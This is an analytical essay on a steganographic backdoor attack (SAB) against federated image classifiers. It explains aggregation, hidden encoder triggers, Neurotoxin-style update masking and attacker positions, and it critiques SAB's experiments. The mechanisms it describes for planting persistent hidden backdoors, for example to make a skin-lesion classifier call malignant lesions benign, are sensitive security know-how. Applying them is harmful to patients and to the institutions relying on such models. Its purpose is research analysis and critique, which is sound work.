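# What an attacker can see and change in a steganographic backdoor attack on federated learning

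## Federated learning, backdoors and the two attacker positions

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them and sends out the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) and called the owners "clients". Their main example was the phone, where photographs and typed messages could improve the software without leaving the device. They noted that clients must still trust the server to some extent.

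In a backdoor attack on federated learning, the attacker trains the shared model to give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input carries a particular mark, and to behave normally otherwise. In a steganographic backdoor attack, the mark is a change to an image that people do not notice. To plant the backdoor during training, the attacker needs a position among the clients or at the server.

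Suppose several hospitals want a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. No hospital has enough photographs alone, and none may share them with the others, so they hire a company to run the training. *SAB* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) uses this kind of arrangement to distinguish two attackers: the outsourcing company, which runs the server, and an ordinary client, here one of the hospitals. In federated learning, each client trains on its own hardware, so the company mainly supplies coordination, although *SAB* presents it as a supplier of computing power.

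Federated learning among a few organisations is called cross-silo, and several papers, including *Setup Once, Secure Always*, give hospitals as the standard case. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts its typical size at 2 to 100 clients. In the cross-device form, the clients are phones or other personal devices, up to ten billion of them, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. A phone will probably take part only once in a training run, while a hospital may take part in every round. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker with a single client may have an insignificant effect among phones but an enormous one among organisations.

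### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same steps.

1. The server selects m of the n clients. With phones, it chooses among devices that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. A small group of hospitals would probably all take part.
2. The server sends the selected clients the current global model, G(t), where t is the number of the round. In the template that Avent and colleagues describe, it also sends the program that does the training.
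3. Each selected client i starts from G(t), trains on its own data and ends up with a local model, L_i.
4. Each client sends back its update, the difference L_i − G(t).
5. The server combines the updates by an aggregation rule and obtains the next global model, G(t+1).

The training in step 3 is ordinary gradient descent. The software measures the model's error on a small batch of images and computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the error fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction and repeats the process with the next batch. The update is the sum of these small moves. After a single step, it is the gradient multiplied by a small negative number, which may be why Xu and colleagues call the update a gradient.

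For step 5, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the rule as

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

The sum runs over the m selected clients, and n is the total number of clients. The global learning rate η (eta) sets how far the global model moves in one round. If η equals n/m, the new global model is the plain average of the local models.

In a small example, three hospitals train a model with one parameter, whose value in G(t) is 2.0. Local training changes it to 2.3, 1.9 and 2.4, so the hospitals' updates are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, which sum to 0.6. All three hospitals took part, so n = m = 3. With η = 1, the server adds 0.6/3 = 0.2, and the new global value is 2.2, the average of the three local values. If the server had drawn the same three from a pool of 30 hospitals, it would have added only 0.02 with η = 1 and would have needed η =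 10 to reach 2.2. In a real model, the server does this calculation for every parameter, and one of the image classifiers in the 2016 experiments of McMahan and colleagues had 1,663,370 of them.

In their versions of the rule, Xu and colleagues divide by m where Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide by n, so the same value of η means different things in the two papers. The original rule, FedAvg, also weights each client by the number of training examples it holds. If the third hospital had half of all the photographs and the others a quarter each, the global value would move to 2.25. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that a dishonest client can exploit such weights by lying about the size of its dataset.

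Averaging the parameters of neural networks can produce a poor model, as McMahan and colleagues found with two digit classifiers that had started from different random values. When both classifiers started from the same values and trained on separate data, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. Every client therefore has to receive the global model G(t) before it trains, so that all clients start from the same parameters.

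### Backdoors, triggers and how to measure them

A backdoor's trigger is the input feature that activates it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor attack. The attacker put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class, and the model learned to associate the patch with that class. In the hospital case, an attacker might want the classifier to call any lesion benign if the photograph contains the trigger.

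A trigger can also be something that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe classifiers that label every purple car, or every car with a racing stripe, as a bird. They call this a semantic backdoor, and it works without anyone altering the image when the model is in use. NIST describes backdoor attacks as needing control over both the training data and the test data, which is true of triggers that someone adds to an image. An attacker using an added trigger must have access to the photographs during training and again when a doctor submits one for classification.

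Steganography is the practice of hiding information in an ordinary-looking carrier, such as a photograph, so that observers do not suspect it is there. In a steganographic backdoor, a trained neural network called an encoder hides the trigger by making small changes across the whole image, and the model under attack learns to react to them. The changes are meant to escape the notice of anyone looking through the training images, who would easily see the patch used in BadNets.

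Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. If the classifier labels 940 out of 1,000 marked photographs of malignant lesions as benign, the rate is 94 per cent. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants this accuracy to stay where it would have been without the attack, because the hospitals will check it on photographs without the trigger before they use the model.

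The success rate needs a baseline because a clean classifier also makes mistakes. If a clean classifier already labels 60 of those 1,000 malignant lesions as benign, the backdoor accounts for at most 88 percentage points of the success rate. The formula Nguyen and colleagues give does not subtract these errors. It also does not exclude images that already belong to the chosen class, so the success rate is easier to interpret when the experimenters have left those images out.

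Federated learning adds a third measure, persistence, which is how long the backdoor keeps working after the last malicious update. Updates from honest clients tend to weaken the backdoor over time. According to NIST, most backdoors disappear from the model if the compromised clients do not take part regularly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues require only that the backdoor work well for at least one round to count an attack as successful, though they also aim for more. How much persistence an attacker needs depends on how the hospitals use the model. If they install one finished version, the backdoor only has to be present in that version. If training continues for as long as the model is in service, the backdoor has to last or the attacker has to renew it.

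### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and limits on both

An attacker can corrupt the global model through a client in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training data and lets the software compute the update as usual. Someone who can edit a hospital's image archive but has no access to its training software could do this. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself before it goes to the server. In the worked round, the third hospital's unaltered update was +0.4. An attacker in control of its software could send +3.1 instead, which would make the new global value 3.1 rather than 2.2.

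Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as the weaker of the two because it can only lead to poisoned updates that the normal training procedure could have produced. A defence that withstands arbitrary updates would therefore also withstand poisoned data, but the reverse does not follow.

One technique that bears on both is differential privacy. Its purpose is to keep a trained model from revealing whose data went into it. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, adapted it to federated learning by limiting the size of each client's update and then adding random noise to the average. The limiting step, called clipping, replaces an update Δ by

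Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, taken over all its parameters, and S is the largest length allowed. Updates shorter than S pass unchanged, and longer ones shrink to length S but keep their direction. With S = 0.3, the third hospital's +0.4 becomes +0.3, and so does the attacker's +3.1.

The guarantee compares two training sets, d and d′, that differ only in that one of them contains all the data of one additional client. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any such pair and any set R of possible models,

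Pr[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean that any one client's presence makes less difference to the outcome. In their main experiment, on a language model with 763,430 users, McMahan and colleagues reached ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹ and matched the 17.5 per cent accuracy of the model without privacy protection. To do this, they used about 5,000 users in each round instead of 100, which took roughly 60 times the computation. An ε of 4.6 still allows one user's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 100.

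For a given S, the noise in the average is inversely proportional to the number of clients in the round. If three hospitals used the same ratio of noise to clipping limit as those 5,000 users, the noise in their average would be more than 1,600 times as large. Results from phones are therefore a poor guide to how much differential privacy would degrade a model trained by a small group of organisations.

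Differential privacy helps defend against backdoors because clipping limits how much any one client can contribute and the added noise obscures what remains. NIST judges that it can mitigate model poisoning to some extent, though it usually reduces accuracy. The protection also depends on who does the clipping and who adds the noise. In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the client's own software clips the update, so the server has to clip it again on arrival to protect against dishonest clients. The server adds the noise, and the clients have to trust it to do so.

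### What to ask about an attacker

A success rate of 94 per cent means little unless we know what the attacker needed to achieve it. Security researchers specify this in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, a claim that a system is secure is hard to test, because anyone defending the claim can dismiss a successful attack as too strong to count. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

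Published attacks often rely on assumptions that favor the attacker. Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited*, examined 48 papers on attacks against federated learning and found at least one questionable assumption or evaluation flaw in every one. Recurring problems included the fraction of clients that the attacker controls and how the experimenters divided the data among clients.

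In the hospital example, attackers in the two positions have the same goal, a global model with a working backdoor and normal main-task accuracy, but they differ in knowledge and capabilities. A position depends on what the attacker can access, not on who owns the machine. The attacker in a client's position may be the hospital itself, a member of its staff or an intruder who has taken over its computer, and the same applies to the company. One attacker can also hold both positions. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) allows for clients that collude with the server, and the company could run a client of its own.

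Existing checklists cover only part of this. NIST's list of attacker capabilities applies to machine learning in general and has no entry for the choice of clients. Avent and colleagues offer a list made for federated learning, but they set the compromised server aside, and most of the backdoor attacks that Nguyen and colleagues survey assume an honest one. Six questions cover both positions:

1. Does the attacker see the global model? It may have no access to the parameters, an outdated copy from an earlier round, or the current version.
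2. Does it see the updates of other clients? It might see each one separately, or only their sum, which is all that a server sees under the cryptographic protocol known as secure aggregation. It might also see none of them and have to infer what it can from successive global models.
3. Can it change training data? Here it matters whose data they are, and whether the attacker can change the labels as well as the images.
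4. Can it change updates before the server combines them? If so, the next thing to ask is whether anything limits their size or checks how the client computed them.
5. Can it change the aggregation rule or the global model? An attacker who can edit the global model directly has no need to get a malicious update through the averaging.
6. Can it choose who takes part? An attacker whose client the server selects once has a single opportunity, while one who controls selection can bring the same client back in every round.

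## The SAB attack: a hidden image trigger and the capabilities each step needs

The SAB attack combines a trigger that a neural network hides in an image with two changes to the malicious client's update. Xu and colleagues consider an attacker who is one of the clients. Because every client receives the global model, the attacker knows its structure and current parameters. The attacker can alter its training data, the parameters it has received and the update it sends back, even drastically.

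The outsourcing company receives the organisations' updates and can change both the global model and the aggregation rule, while a client can change only its own local model and the update it uploads. BadNets earlier considered a similar dishonest company, an outside firm that customers hire to do all of their training. That firm works with the training data directly, whereas the company in SAB never receives the hospitals' photographs.

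In their threat model, Xu and colleagues do not say whether a client can learn anything about other clients' updates, whether the company sees updates individually or only as a sum, or whether either attacker can influence who takes part. In Algorithm 1, their step-by-step listing of the attack, the server draws the clients at random, only clients behave maliciously, and the dishonest company has no part.

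### A text string hidden across the image

The method for hiding the trigger comes from *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), which was designed to put invisible hyperlinks in printed photographs for a phone camera to read, as it reads a QR code. *StegaStamp* trains two neural networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a photograph and a string of 100 bits and produces a residual image, which is a small change to each colour value of each pixel. Adding the residual to the photograph gives the marked version, from which the decoder tries to recover the string. During training, software blurs, tilts, recolours and compresses the marked image before it reaches the decoder, so that the string survives printing and photographing. In 1,890 test photographs of prints and screens, the decoder recovered 98.7 per cent of the bits on average.

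A SAB attacker needs the decoder only while training the encoder. The classifier under attack then learns to associate the encoder's pixel changes with a class, which does not require decoding the hidden string.

Training the encoder means reducing a weighted sum of four error terms, called losses:

- The image loss measures how far the pixels of the marked image differ from those of the original.
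- The perceptual loss, LPIPS, compares the same two images through features that a trained neural network extracts from them. It is meant to track what people would notice.
- The critic loss comes from a third network, which learns to tell marked images from unmarked ones. The encoder does better on this loss the more often it fools the critic.
- The message loss, a cross-entropy, rises when the decoder gives a low probability to the correct bits.

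The message loss conflicts with the image, perceptual and critic losses, because it rewards changes that a network can read while they reward changes that nobody notices. When Tancik and colleagues lengthened the string from 100 to 200 bits, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the original in decibels, fell from 28.5 to 21.8. Even with 100 bits, people could sometimes see the residual in large smooth areas. A photograph of a mole surrounded by plain skin has such areas, so this kind of trigger may be hard to hide in the hospital example.

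Xu and colleagues keep all four losses. They write the image loss as the marked image minus the original. An encoder could reduce that number simply by darkening the picture, so they presumably mean the size of the difference, as in StegaStamp. Their test images are at most 32 × 32 pixels, compared with StegaStamp's 400 × 400, so the encoder has at most 1,024 pixels in which to hide the string instead of 160,000.

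### A different trigger for every image

The encoder computes a new residual for each photograph, so two photographs carry different pixel changes even if the hidden string is the same. Li, Li and colleagues had already built a backdoor with this property from StegaStamp's networks and losses in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020). They call a trigger sample-specific if T(x) ≠ T(y) for any two different images x and y, where T(x) is the trigger for image x.

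The BadNets patch is the same for every image, and several defences rely on that. Neural Cleanse searches for one small pattern that would make the model assign any image to a given class. STRIP overlays a suspect image with other pictures and flags it if the model's prediction hardly varies, since a fixed patch tends to keep working under the overlay. Both defences did worse against the sample-specific trigger than against the patch.

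Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can change some of the training images and their labels but knows nothing about the model or the training procedure. Once the model is in use, the attacker can only submit images. The researchers took 100,000 photographs from 200 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, marked and relabelled a tenth of them, and trained a classifier on the full set. The attack success rate was 99.5 per cent, and main-task accuracy was 85.5 per cent, against 85.8 for a clean model. Marking 2 per cent of the images was enough for a success rate above 95 per cent. The experiment used ordinary training on a single pooled dataset, so there were no honest clients whose updates could dilute the backdoor.

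In the same experiments, an encoder trained on photographs of faces had a success rate of 99.4 per cent on ImageNet, almost matching one trained on ImageNet itself. A company without access to the hospitals' photographs could therefore probably train its encoder on public images of the same size.

Li and colleagues also took the residual computed for one photograph and added it to another. On ImageNet, the success rate fell to 23.3 per cent, so an attacker would have to run the encoder on each photograph it wanted the model to misclassify. On photographs of faces, the rate stayed at 98.1 per cent, perhaps because faces resemble each other. It is unclear whether a residual would transfer as well between photographs of skin lesions. If it did, an attacker could prepare one in advance and reuse it.

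How well such a trigger is hidden depends on the measure. In the ImageNet experiment, the largest change to a single pixel value averaged 83 on a scale from 0 to 255. The sample-specific trigger had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.2 decibels, compared with 45.8 for an older attack that faintly blends one fixed pattern into every image. A higher ratio means less distortion. Li and colleagues still thought that their own images looked natural and that the blended pattern was quite obvious, especially against dark backgrounds.

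SAB's trigger follows the same design, although Xu and colleagues cite StegaStamp but not the earlier backdoor. They add the federated setting and the changes to the update. The hidden string also comes from the image's real class, whereas in the earlier attack it stands for the attacker's chosen class. If the same rule applies when the model is in use, an attacker who wants a malignant lesion classified as benign has to hide the string for "malignant" in the photograph, and so has to know or guess the correct diagnosis. StegaStamp is also used in backdoors outside federated learning, for instance in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025).

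### Triggers in the frequency domain

An attacker can also hide a trigger without training an encoder. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. The phases carry most of what makes an object recognisable. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection*, therefore leave the phases alone and mix some of the amplitudes of a trigger picture into the image:

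A′ = [(1 − α)A + αA_trigger] · M + A(1 − M)

A is the image's own amplitude at each frequency, and α is the share that comes from the trigger picture. M is 1 for low frequencies, which carry the broad variations of light and colour, and 0 for the rest. Converting A′ and the original phases back into pixels gives the marked image. One of the three test collections, ISIC-2019, has 25,331 images of skin disease, and the attacker's chosen class there was the melanocytic nevus, or common mole. That test closely resembles the attack on the hospitals' classifier.

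The attacker in that work is a client that controls its data, training settings and update, and scales up the update before sending it. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain*, use another frequency trigger and state that their attacker cannot change the server's aggregation rule and does not need to know it. Neither threat model includes a dishonest company that runs the server, and among these attacks only SAB names one.

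### Where honest clients leave the model alone

Honest updates can erase the backdoor even when its trigger is hidden. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a backdoor that depends on one parameter. The attacker raises that parameter and then stops taking part. If the main task also uses the parameter, honest clients may lower it again, and the chance that the attacker's value has survived shrinks with every round. But most of the length of the honest clients' combined update comes from a small share of the parameters, so the attacker can use the others, which honest updates change less.

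To find that room, a Neurotoxin attacker uses the combined update from the previous round to predict the next one. It leaves the parameters that changed most untouched while training on poisoned data. A client needs two consecutive global models to calculate the combined update, G(t) − G(t−1). A hospital that takes part in every round has both, but a phone that the server selects once has only G(t).

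Zhang and colleagues measured persistence as the number of rounds for which the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50 per cent. An ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 122 in a next-word prediction model with a single common word as the trigger. Their attacker controls fewer than 1 per cent of the devices, takes part in a limited number of rounds and may upload any update, which the server then clips. In a larger simulation with 100 devices in each round, 150 of the 300,000 updates were malicious, and Neurotoxin extended persistence from 56 rounds to 154.

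The advantage shrinks if the server adds noise. A small amount cut Neurotoxin's persistence from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary attack's fell from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise has a larger relative effect on parameters that honest clients rarely change. They also concede that Neurotoxin may fail if the ordinary attack cannot insert a backdoor for even one round.

Nguyen and colleagues group Neurotoxin with attacks that poison only part of the model. An earlier attack in this group used second derivatives of the model's error to estimate which parameters matter least to the main task. *STAIN-FL* (2026) combines masked updates with triggers drawn from natural conditions in surveillance video. In the most worrying setting, the success rate peaked at only 56.7 per cent, but under FedAvg it stayed above 25 per cent for an average of 336 rounds after the attack.

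### SAB's two changes to the update

Xu and colleagues say Neurotoxin inspired the change they call bottom-95%. The attacker computes a gradient on its marked images, sets the largest 5 per cent of the values to zero and keeps the rest. The other change, Sparse-update, sets a random 20 per cent of the values to zero.

This example shows the effect on an update of ten numbers. It drops the top 10 per cent, which is the one value largest by absolute value, because 5 per cent would be half a number. Sparse-update then removes two values at random, here the fourth and the ninth. The last two rows show, for comparison, the previous change in the global model and the result of Neurotoxin's rule, which also leaves out one parameter.

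| Parameter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's update | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Without its largest value | 0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| After Sparse-update as well | 0 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Previous change in the global model | +0.1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
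| Attacker's update under Neurotoxin's rule | +0.9 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

SAB and Neurotoxin remove different values here. Honest clients changed parameter 2 most in the previous round and barely touch parameter 1, so a Neurotoxin attacker avoids parameter 2 and keeps the large change to parameter 1. A SAB attacker removes that large change and keeps a small one to parameter 2, which honest clients will probably overwrite.

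The difference comes from equation 8, in which Xu and colleagues rank the values of the attacker's own gradient. Their explanation follows Neurotoxin and relies instead on places where honest gradients are small. The two rules agree only if the attacker's largest values fall on the parameters that honest clients change most. Xu and colleagues undermine this explanation by writing that the largest values in backdoored and clean gradients often fall in different places. They report that bottom-95% made the backdoor last longer, but if equation 8 describes what they ran, there must be another reason. Removing the largest values may force the backdoor to spread over more parameters.

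Algorithm 1 can be read differently. In it, the attacker ranks a gradient written as g, without the superscript that marks the attacker's own gradient, and Zhang and colleagues use g for the downloaded gradient. If SAB ranks the downloaded gradient, as Neurotoxin does, its attacker needs two successive global models, whereas under equation 8 the attacker needs only the current one.

Xu and colleagues also leave unclear when the attacker applies the rule. Equation 8 describes a single step of local training, but elsewhere they write that the largest 5 per cent of values never reach the server. The two descriptions are equivalent if the client takes one step. With several steps, the largest values may belong to different parameters each time, so the finished update could include changes to every parameter. A Neurotoxin attacker avoids this problem by choosing the parameters once, before training.

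Both SAB changes make the update shorter. In the example, removing the largest value cuts its length from 1.36 to 1.02, and Sparse-update cuts it further to 0.81. A server that clipped updates at length 1 would shorten the original but leave the final version unchanged. However, the changes also discard part of what the attacker's model learned about the trigger.

Xu and colleagues adapted Sparse-update from PartFedAvg, which they describe as a common defence against backdoors. *Secure Partial Aggregation Making Federated Learning More Robust* describes a similar defence, in which each client uploads only a proportion of its parameters. SAB explains why an attacker would use a defence in terms of the trigger's size. A patch in the corner of an image supposedly affects the gradient only at fixed places, so zeroing those places disables it, while a trigger spread over the whole image affects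 the gradient everywhere and survives the loss of a fifth of it.

This argument assumes that positions in the image match positions in the update, which is mostly untrue of the convolutional networks that Xu and colleagues use. These networks slide the same small filters across the whole image, so a corner patch and a full-size trigger pass through the same parameters. Their other explanation is more plausible. Randomly zeroing values resembles dropout, a standard technique for preventing a network from fitting its training data too closely, and may help the backdoor work on images that the attacker did not train on.

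### Whose updates lose a fifth of their values?

The description of Sparse-update contains an ambiguity that affects the threat model itself. Equation 9, in the notation for rounds used earlier, is

G(t+1) = G(t) − Σ random80%(θ_k)

The sum runs over the clients in the round, and random80% keeps a random 80 per cent of the values and zeroes the rest. The symbol θ_k must stand for client k's update in gradient form, because subtracting whole local models would ruin the global one. In Xu and colleagues' equation, every client's update loses a fifth of its values, whether the client is honest or malicious. But in Algorithm 1, only the malicious client zeroes values, and honest clients upload their full updates. The description of the experimental settings refers only to "clients", so it does not settle whether honest clients also zero values.

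A malicious client can zero part of its own update but cannot make the other hospitals do the same. The server could do this by zeroing values as the updates arrive, or by building the step into the training program it sends out. Only the company could therefore impose what Equation 9 describes, unless honest clients already upload partial updates as a defence. In that case, the attacker would depend on a feature of the system that it had not chosen.

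The two versions should also differ in how long the backdoor lasts. If only the attacker zeroes values, honest clients keep overwriting the backdoor at full strength. If every client does, each parameter receives on average only four fifths of the honest change it would otherwise get. If the backdoor fades in proportion to that change, this alone would make it last about 25 per cent more rounds, whatever the trigger looks like.

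Apart from this version of Sparse-update, SAB does not use the company's additional powers. It changes the update mainly to make the backdoor persist, which matters less to a company that can edit the version of the model it delivers. SAB also does not explain where a dishonest company would get marked training images without the hospitals' photographs, though the company could use public images or run its own client.

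Neither position alone lets the attacker mark a photograph when the classifier is in use. A hospital can mark the photographs it handles, but the company would need an accomplice or a service through which the images pass. The table lists what each step requires, assuming the server sees updates individually.

| Step | Capability it needs | Client | Outsourcing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder | Images of the right size, with no access to the model | Yes | Yes, with public images |
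| Mark and relabel training images | Control of some training data | Yes, its own | Only with data of its own |
| Train on the marked images | The current global model | Yes, when the server selects it | Yes, in every round |
| Drop the largest 5 per cent of the attacker's gradient (equation 8) | Control of the attacker's own training | Yes | Yes, by running a client |
| Avoid the parameters that honest clients change most (Neurotoxin's rule) | Successive global models or the other clients' updates | Yes, if it has the previous global model | Yes |
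| Zero 20 per cent of the attacker's update (Algorithm 1) | Control of one update | Yes | Yes |
| Zero 20 per cent of every update (equation 9) | Control of all updates or of all clients' software | No | Yes |
| Change the global model or the aggregation rule | Control of the server | No | Yes, though Algorithm 1 does not use it |
| Mark a photograph when the model is in use | The encoder and access to the photograph before classification | Only for photographs it handles | Only if photographs pass through its systems |

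## What the SAB experiments show and what they grant the attacker

Xu and colleagues' threat model includes two attackers, a client and an outsourcing company, but they tested SAB only from the client's position. None of their experiments has a dishonest server, so the results don't show how well the attack would work for a company.

The SAB experiments simulate 3,000 clients. The server selects 10 in each round, and while the attack runs, one of the 10 is always an attacker. The global model is a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, trained to classify images from one of three collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing in 10 classes. The attack stops at some point between rounds 300 and 400, and from then until round 1,000 only honest clients train the model.

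For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran two attacks with visible triggers. One follows BadNets and puts a small patch in a corner of the image. The other, a distributed attack called DBA, splits its trigger into four small blocks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Images | Attack | Attack success rate, round 300 | Attack success rate, round 1,000 | Main-task accuracy, round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
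| CIFAR-10 | SAB | 98.71 | 90.35 | 86.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 97.58 | 78.01 | 86.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | DBA | 88.44 | 73.71 | 87.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAB | 99.02 | 100.00 | 78.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 100.00 | 99.22 | 78.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | DBA | 96.29 | 88.67 | 78.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SAB | 100.00 | 99.82 | 99.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | BadNets | 96.14 | 84.97 | 99.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DBA | 59.93 | 48.67 | 99.83 |

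The CIFAR-10 results are the best evidence for SAB. SAB and BadNets had almost equal success rates in round 300, but by round 1,000 SAB was 12 percentage points ahead. On CIFAR-100 they hardly differed. All the success rates there are multiples of 1/512, so the test presumably used 512 marked images, and SAB's lead over BadNets in round 1,000 was four images. SAB also took effect more slowly than the other attacks on CIFAR-100. In round 100 its success rate was 64.84 per cent, against 93.36 for BadNets and 83.98 for DBA, although Xu and colleagues conclude that their backdoor is implanted faster.

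Even the baselines lasted a long time. In round 1,000, eight of the nine backdoors were still above the 50 per cent threshold that Zhang and colleagues use to measure survival. By the same measure, Neurotoxin lasted 154 rounds in their larger simulation. That simulation used a language model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something in the SAB set-up helps any backdoor to survive.

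One candidate is the learning rate, which sets the length of each step in local training. Xu and colleagues give 0.001 for honest clients before the attack and 0.02 for the attacker. If honest clients kept that rate during the attack, the attacker's steps were 20 times as long for a gradient of the same size, longer than the other nine clients' steps combined. A server that clipped updates would remove much of this advantage. Zhang and colleagues clip in all their experiments, while Xu and colleagues do not mention clipping.

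### What the comparisons leave out

Xu and colleagues describe the baselines only by their triggers. They do not say whether the BadNets and DBA attackers also dropped the largest 5 per cent of their gradient values and zeroed a fifth of the update. If the BadNets attacker did not, SAB differs from BadNets in both the trigger and the update, and either could account for the 12-point gap on CIFAR-10.

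In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues compared the hidden trigger alone, with bottom-95%, and with both bottom-95% and Sparse-update. They report that bottom-95% made the backdoor last longer and that adding Sparse-update raised the success rate further. They did not test whether these changes would help a visible patch just as much. They quite possibly would, since Neurotoxin's similar change prolonged backdoors with several kinds of trigger. The table also doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

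Problems of this kind are common in the field. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on federated learning, lists differences between papers in the number of attackers, how the server selects clients, and whether malicious clients share a dataset. It also mentions implementation errors that make published results unreliable.

The accuracy figures in the SAB experiments contain at least one error. Xu and colleagues report a "test accuracy loss", defined as the change in main-task accuracy caused by the backdoor. But for BadNets and DBA on CIFAR-10, 15 of the 18 values equal the gap between that attack's accuracy and the accuracy of the attack listed just above it, so they compare one backdoored model with another. The CIFAR-100 values are consistent with a single clean model, with an accuracy of 79.36 per cent in round 1,000. SAB lowered accuracy by 1.34 points there and BadNets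 by 1.22, so neither backdoor would be easy to notice from accuracy alone.

SAB's 99.88 per cent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is harder to believe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of convolutional networks on this dataset, cites published results of 90.14 per cent for LeNet, an early network, and 92.45 per cent for the much larger VGG16. On the 10,000 test images, VGG16 would make 755 mistakes, while SAB's model, trained by thousands of clients including an attacker, would make 12.

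The reported accuracy losses make the result even stranger. Adding them to the backdoored models' accuracies gives the clean model's accuracy, about 87 per cent in round 500 and 99.5 per cent in round 600, while all three backdoored models stay above 99.7 per cent. Perhaps the test images were also in the training set, or Fashion-MNIST was mixed up with MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits. Xu and colleagues point out that the two collections' files are interchangeable. Until someone reproduces the Fashion-MNIST results, the case for SAB rests on the CIFAR results.

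### One attacker in every round

The most generous assumption in the experiment is that an attacker takes part in all 300 rounds of the attack. If the server picked 10 of the 3,000 clients at random each round, an attacker with one client would take part only once in those 300 rounds on average, and would have a 37 per cent chance of never taking part.

Several compromised clients could take those turns between them. Xu and colleagues write of a set of adversaries but do not give its size. If the attacker controls a of the 3,000 clients, the chance that a round has no attacker is

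C(3000 − a, 10) / C(3000, 10) ≈ (1 − a/3000)^10

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. The table gives the result for several values of a.

| Compromised clients | Share of all clients | Average number of attackers per round | Rounds with at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 300 | 10% | 1 | 65% |
| 776 | 26% | 2.6 | 95% |
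| 1,738 | 58% | 5.8 | 99.98% |

The attacker must compromise 300 clients to average one per round, and even then about a third of the rounds have none. To have at least one in 95 per cent of rounds, the attacker needs 776. For a 95 per cent chance of having at least one in all 300 rounds, the attacker needs 1,738, more than half of the total. A typical round would then include five or six compromised clients, unlike the rounds Xu and colleagues simulated.

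Researchers often put attackers on a fixed schedule because it makes attacks easier to compare. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, give a formula for converting a schedule into a share of compromised clients. If one attacker appears every f rounds and the server selects m clients per round, the equivalent share is

ε = 1/(f · m)

With f = 1 and m = 10, this gives 10 per cent, or the 300 clients in the table. Sun and colleagues tried both fixed schedules and random draws on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The results were similar, though the fixed schedule worked slightly better for the attacker. One attacker per round equalled 3.3 per cent of clients, and the backdoor worked less well as the share fell below 1 per cent.

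A fixed schedule is therefore a reasonable simplification when attackers are rare. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends it on the conditions that no round has more than one attacker and that compromised clients are a small part of the total. Neither condition holds when 300 of 3,000 clients are compromised, and about 26 per cent of rounds would then have two or more attackers.

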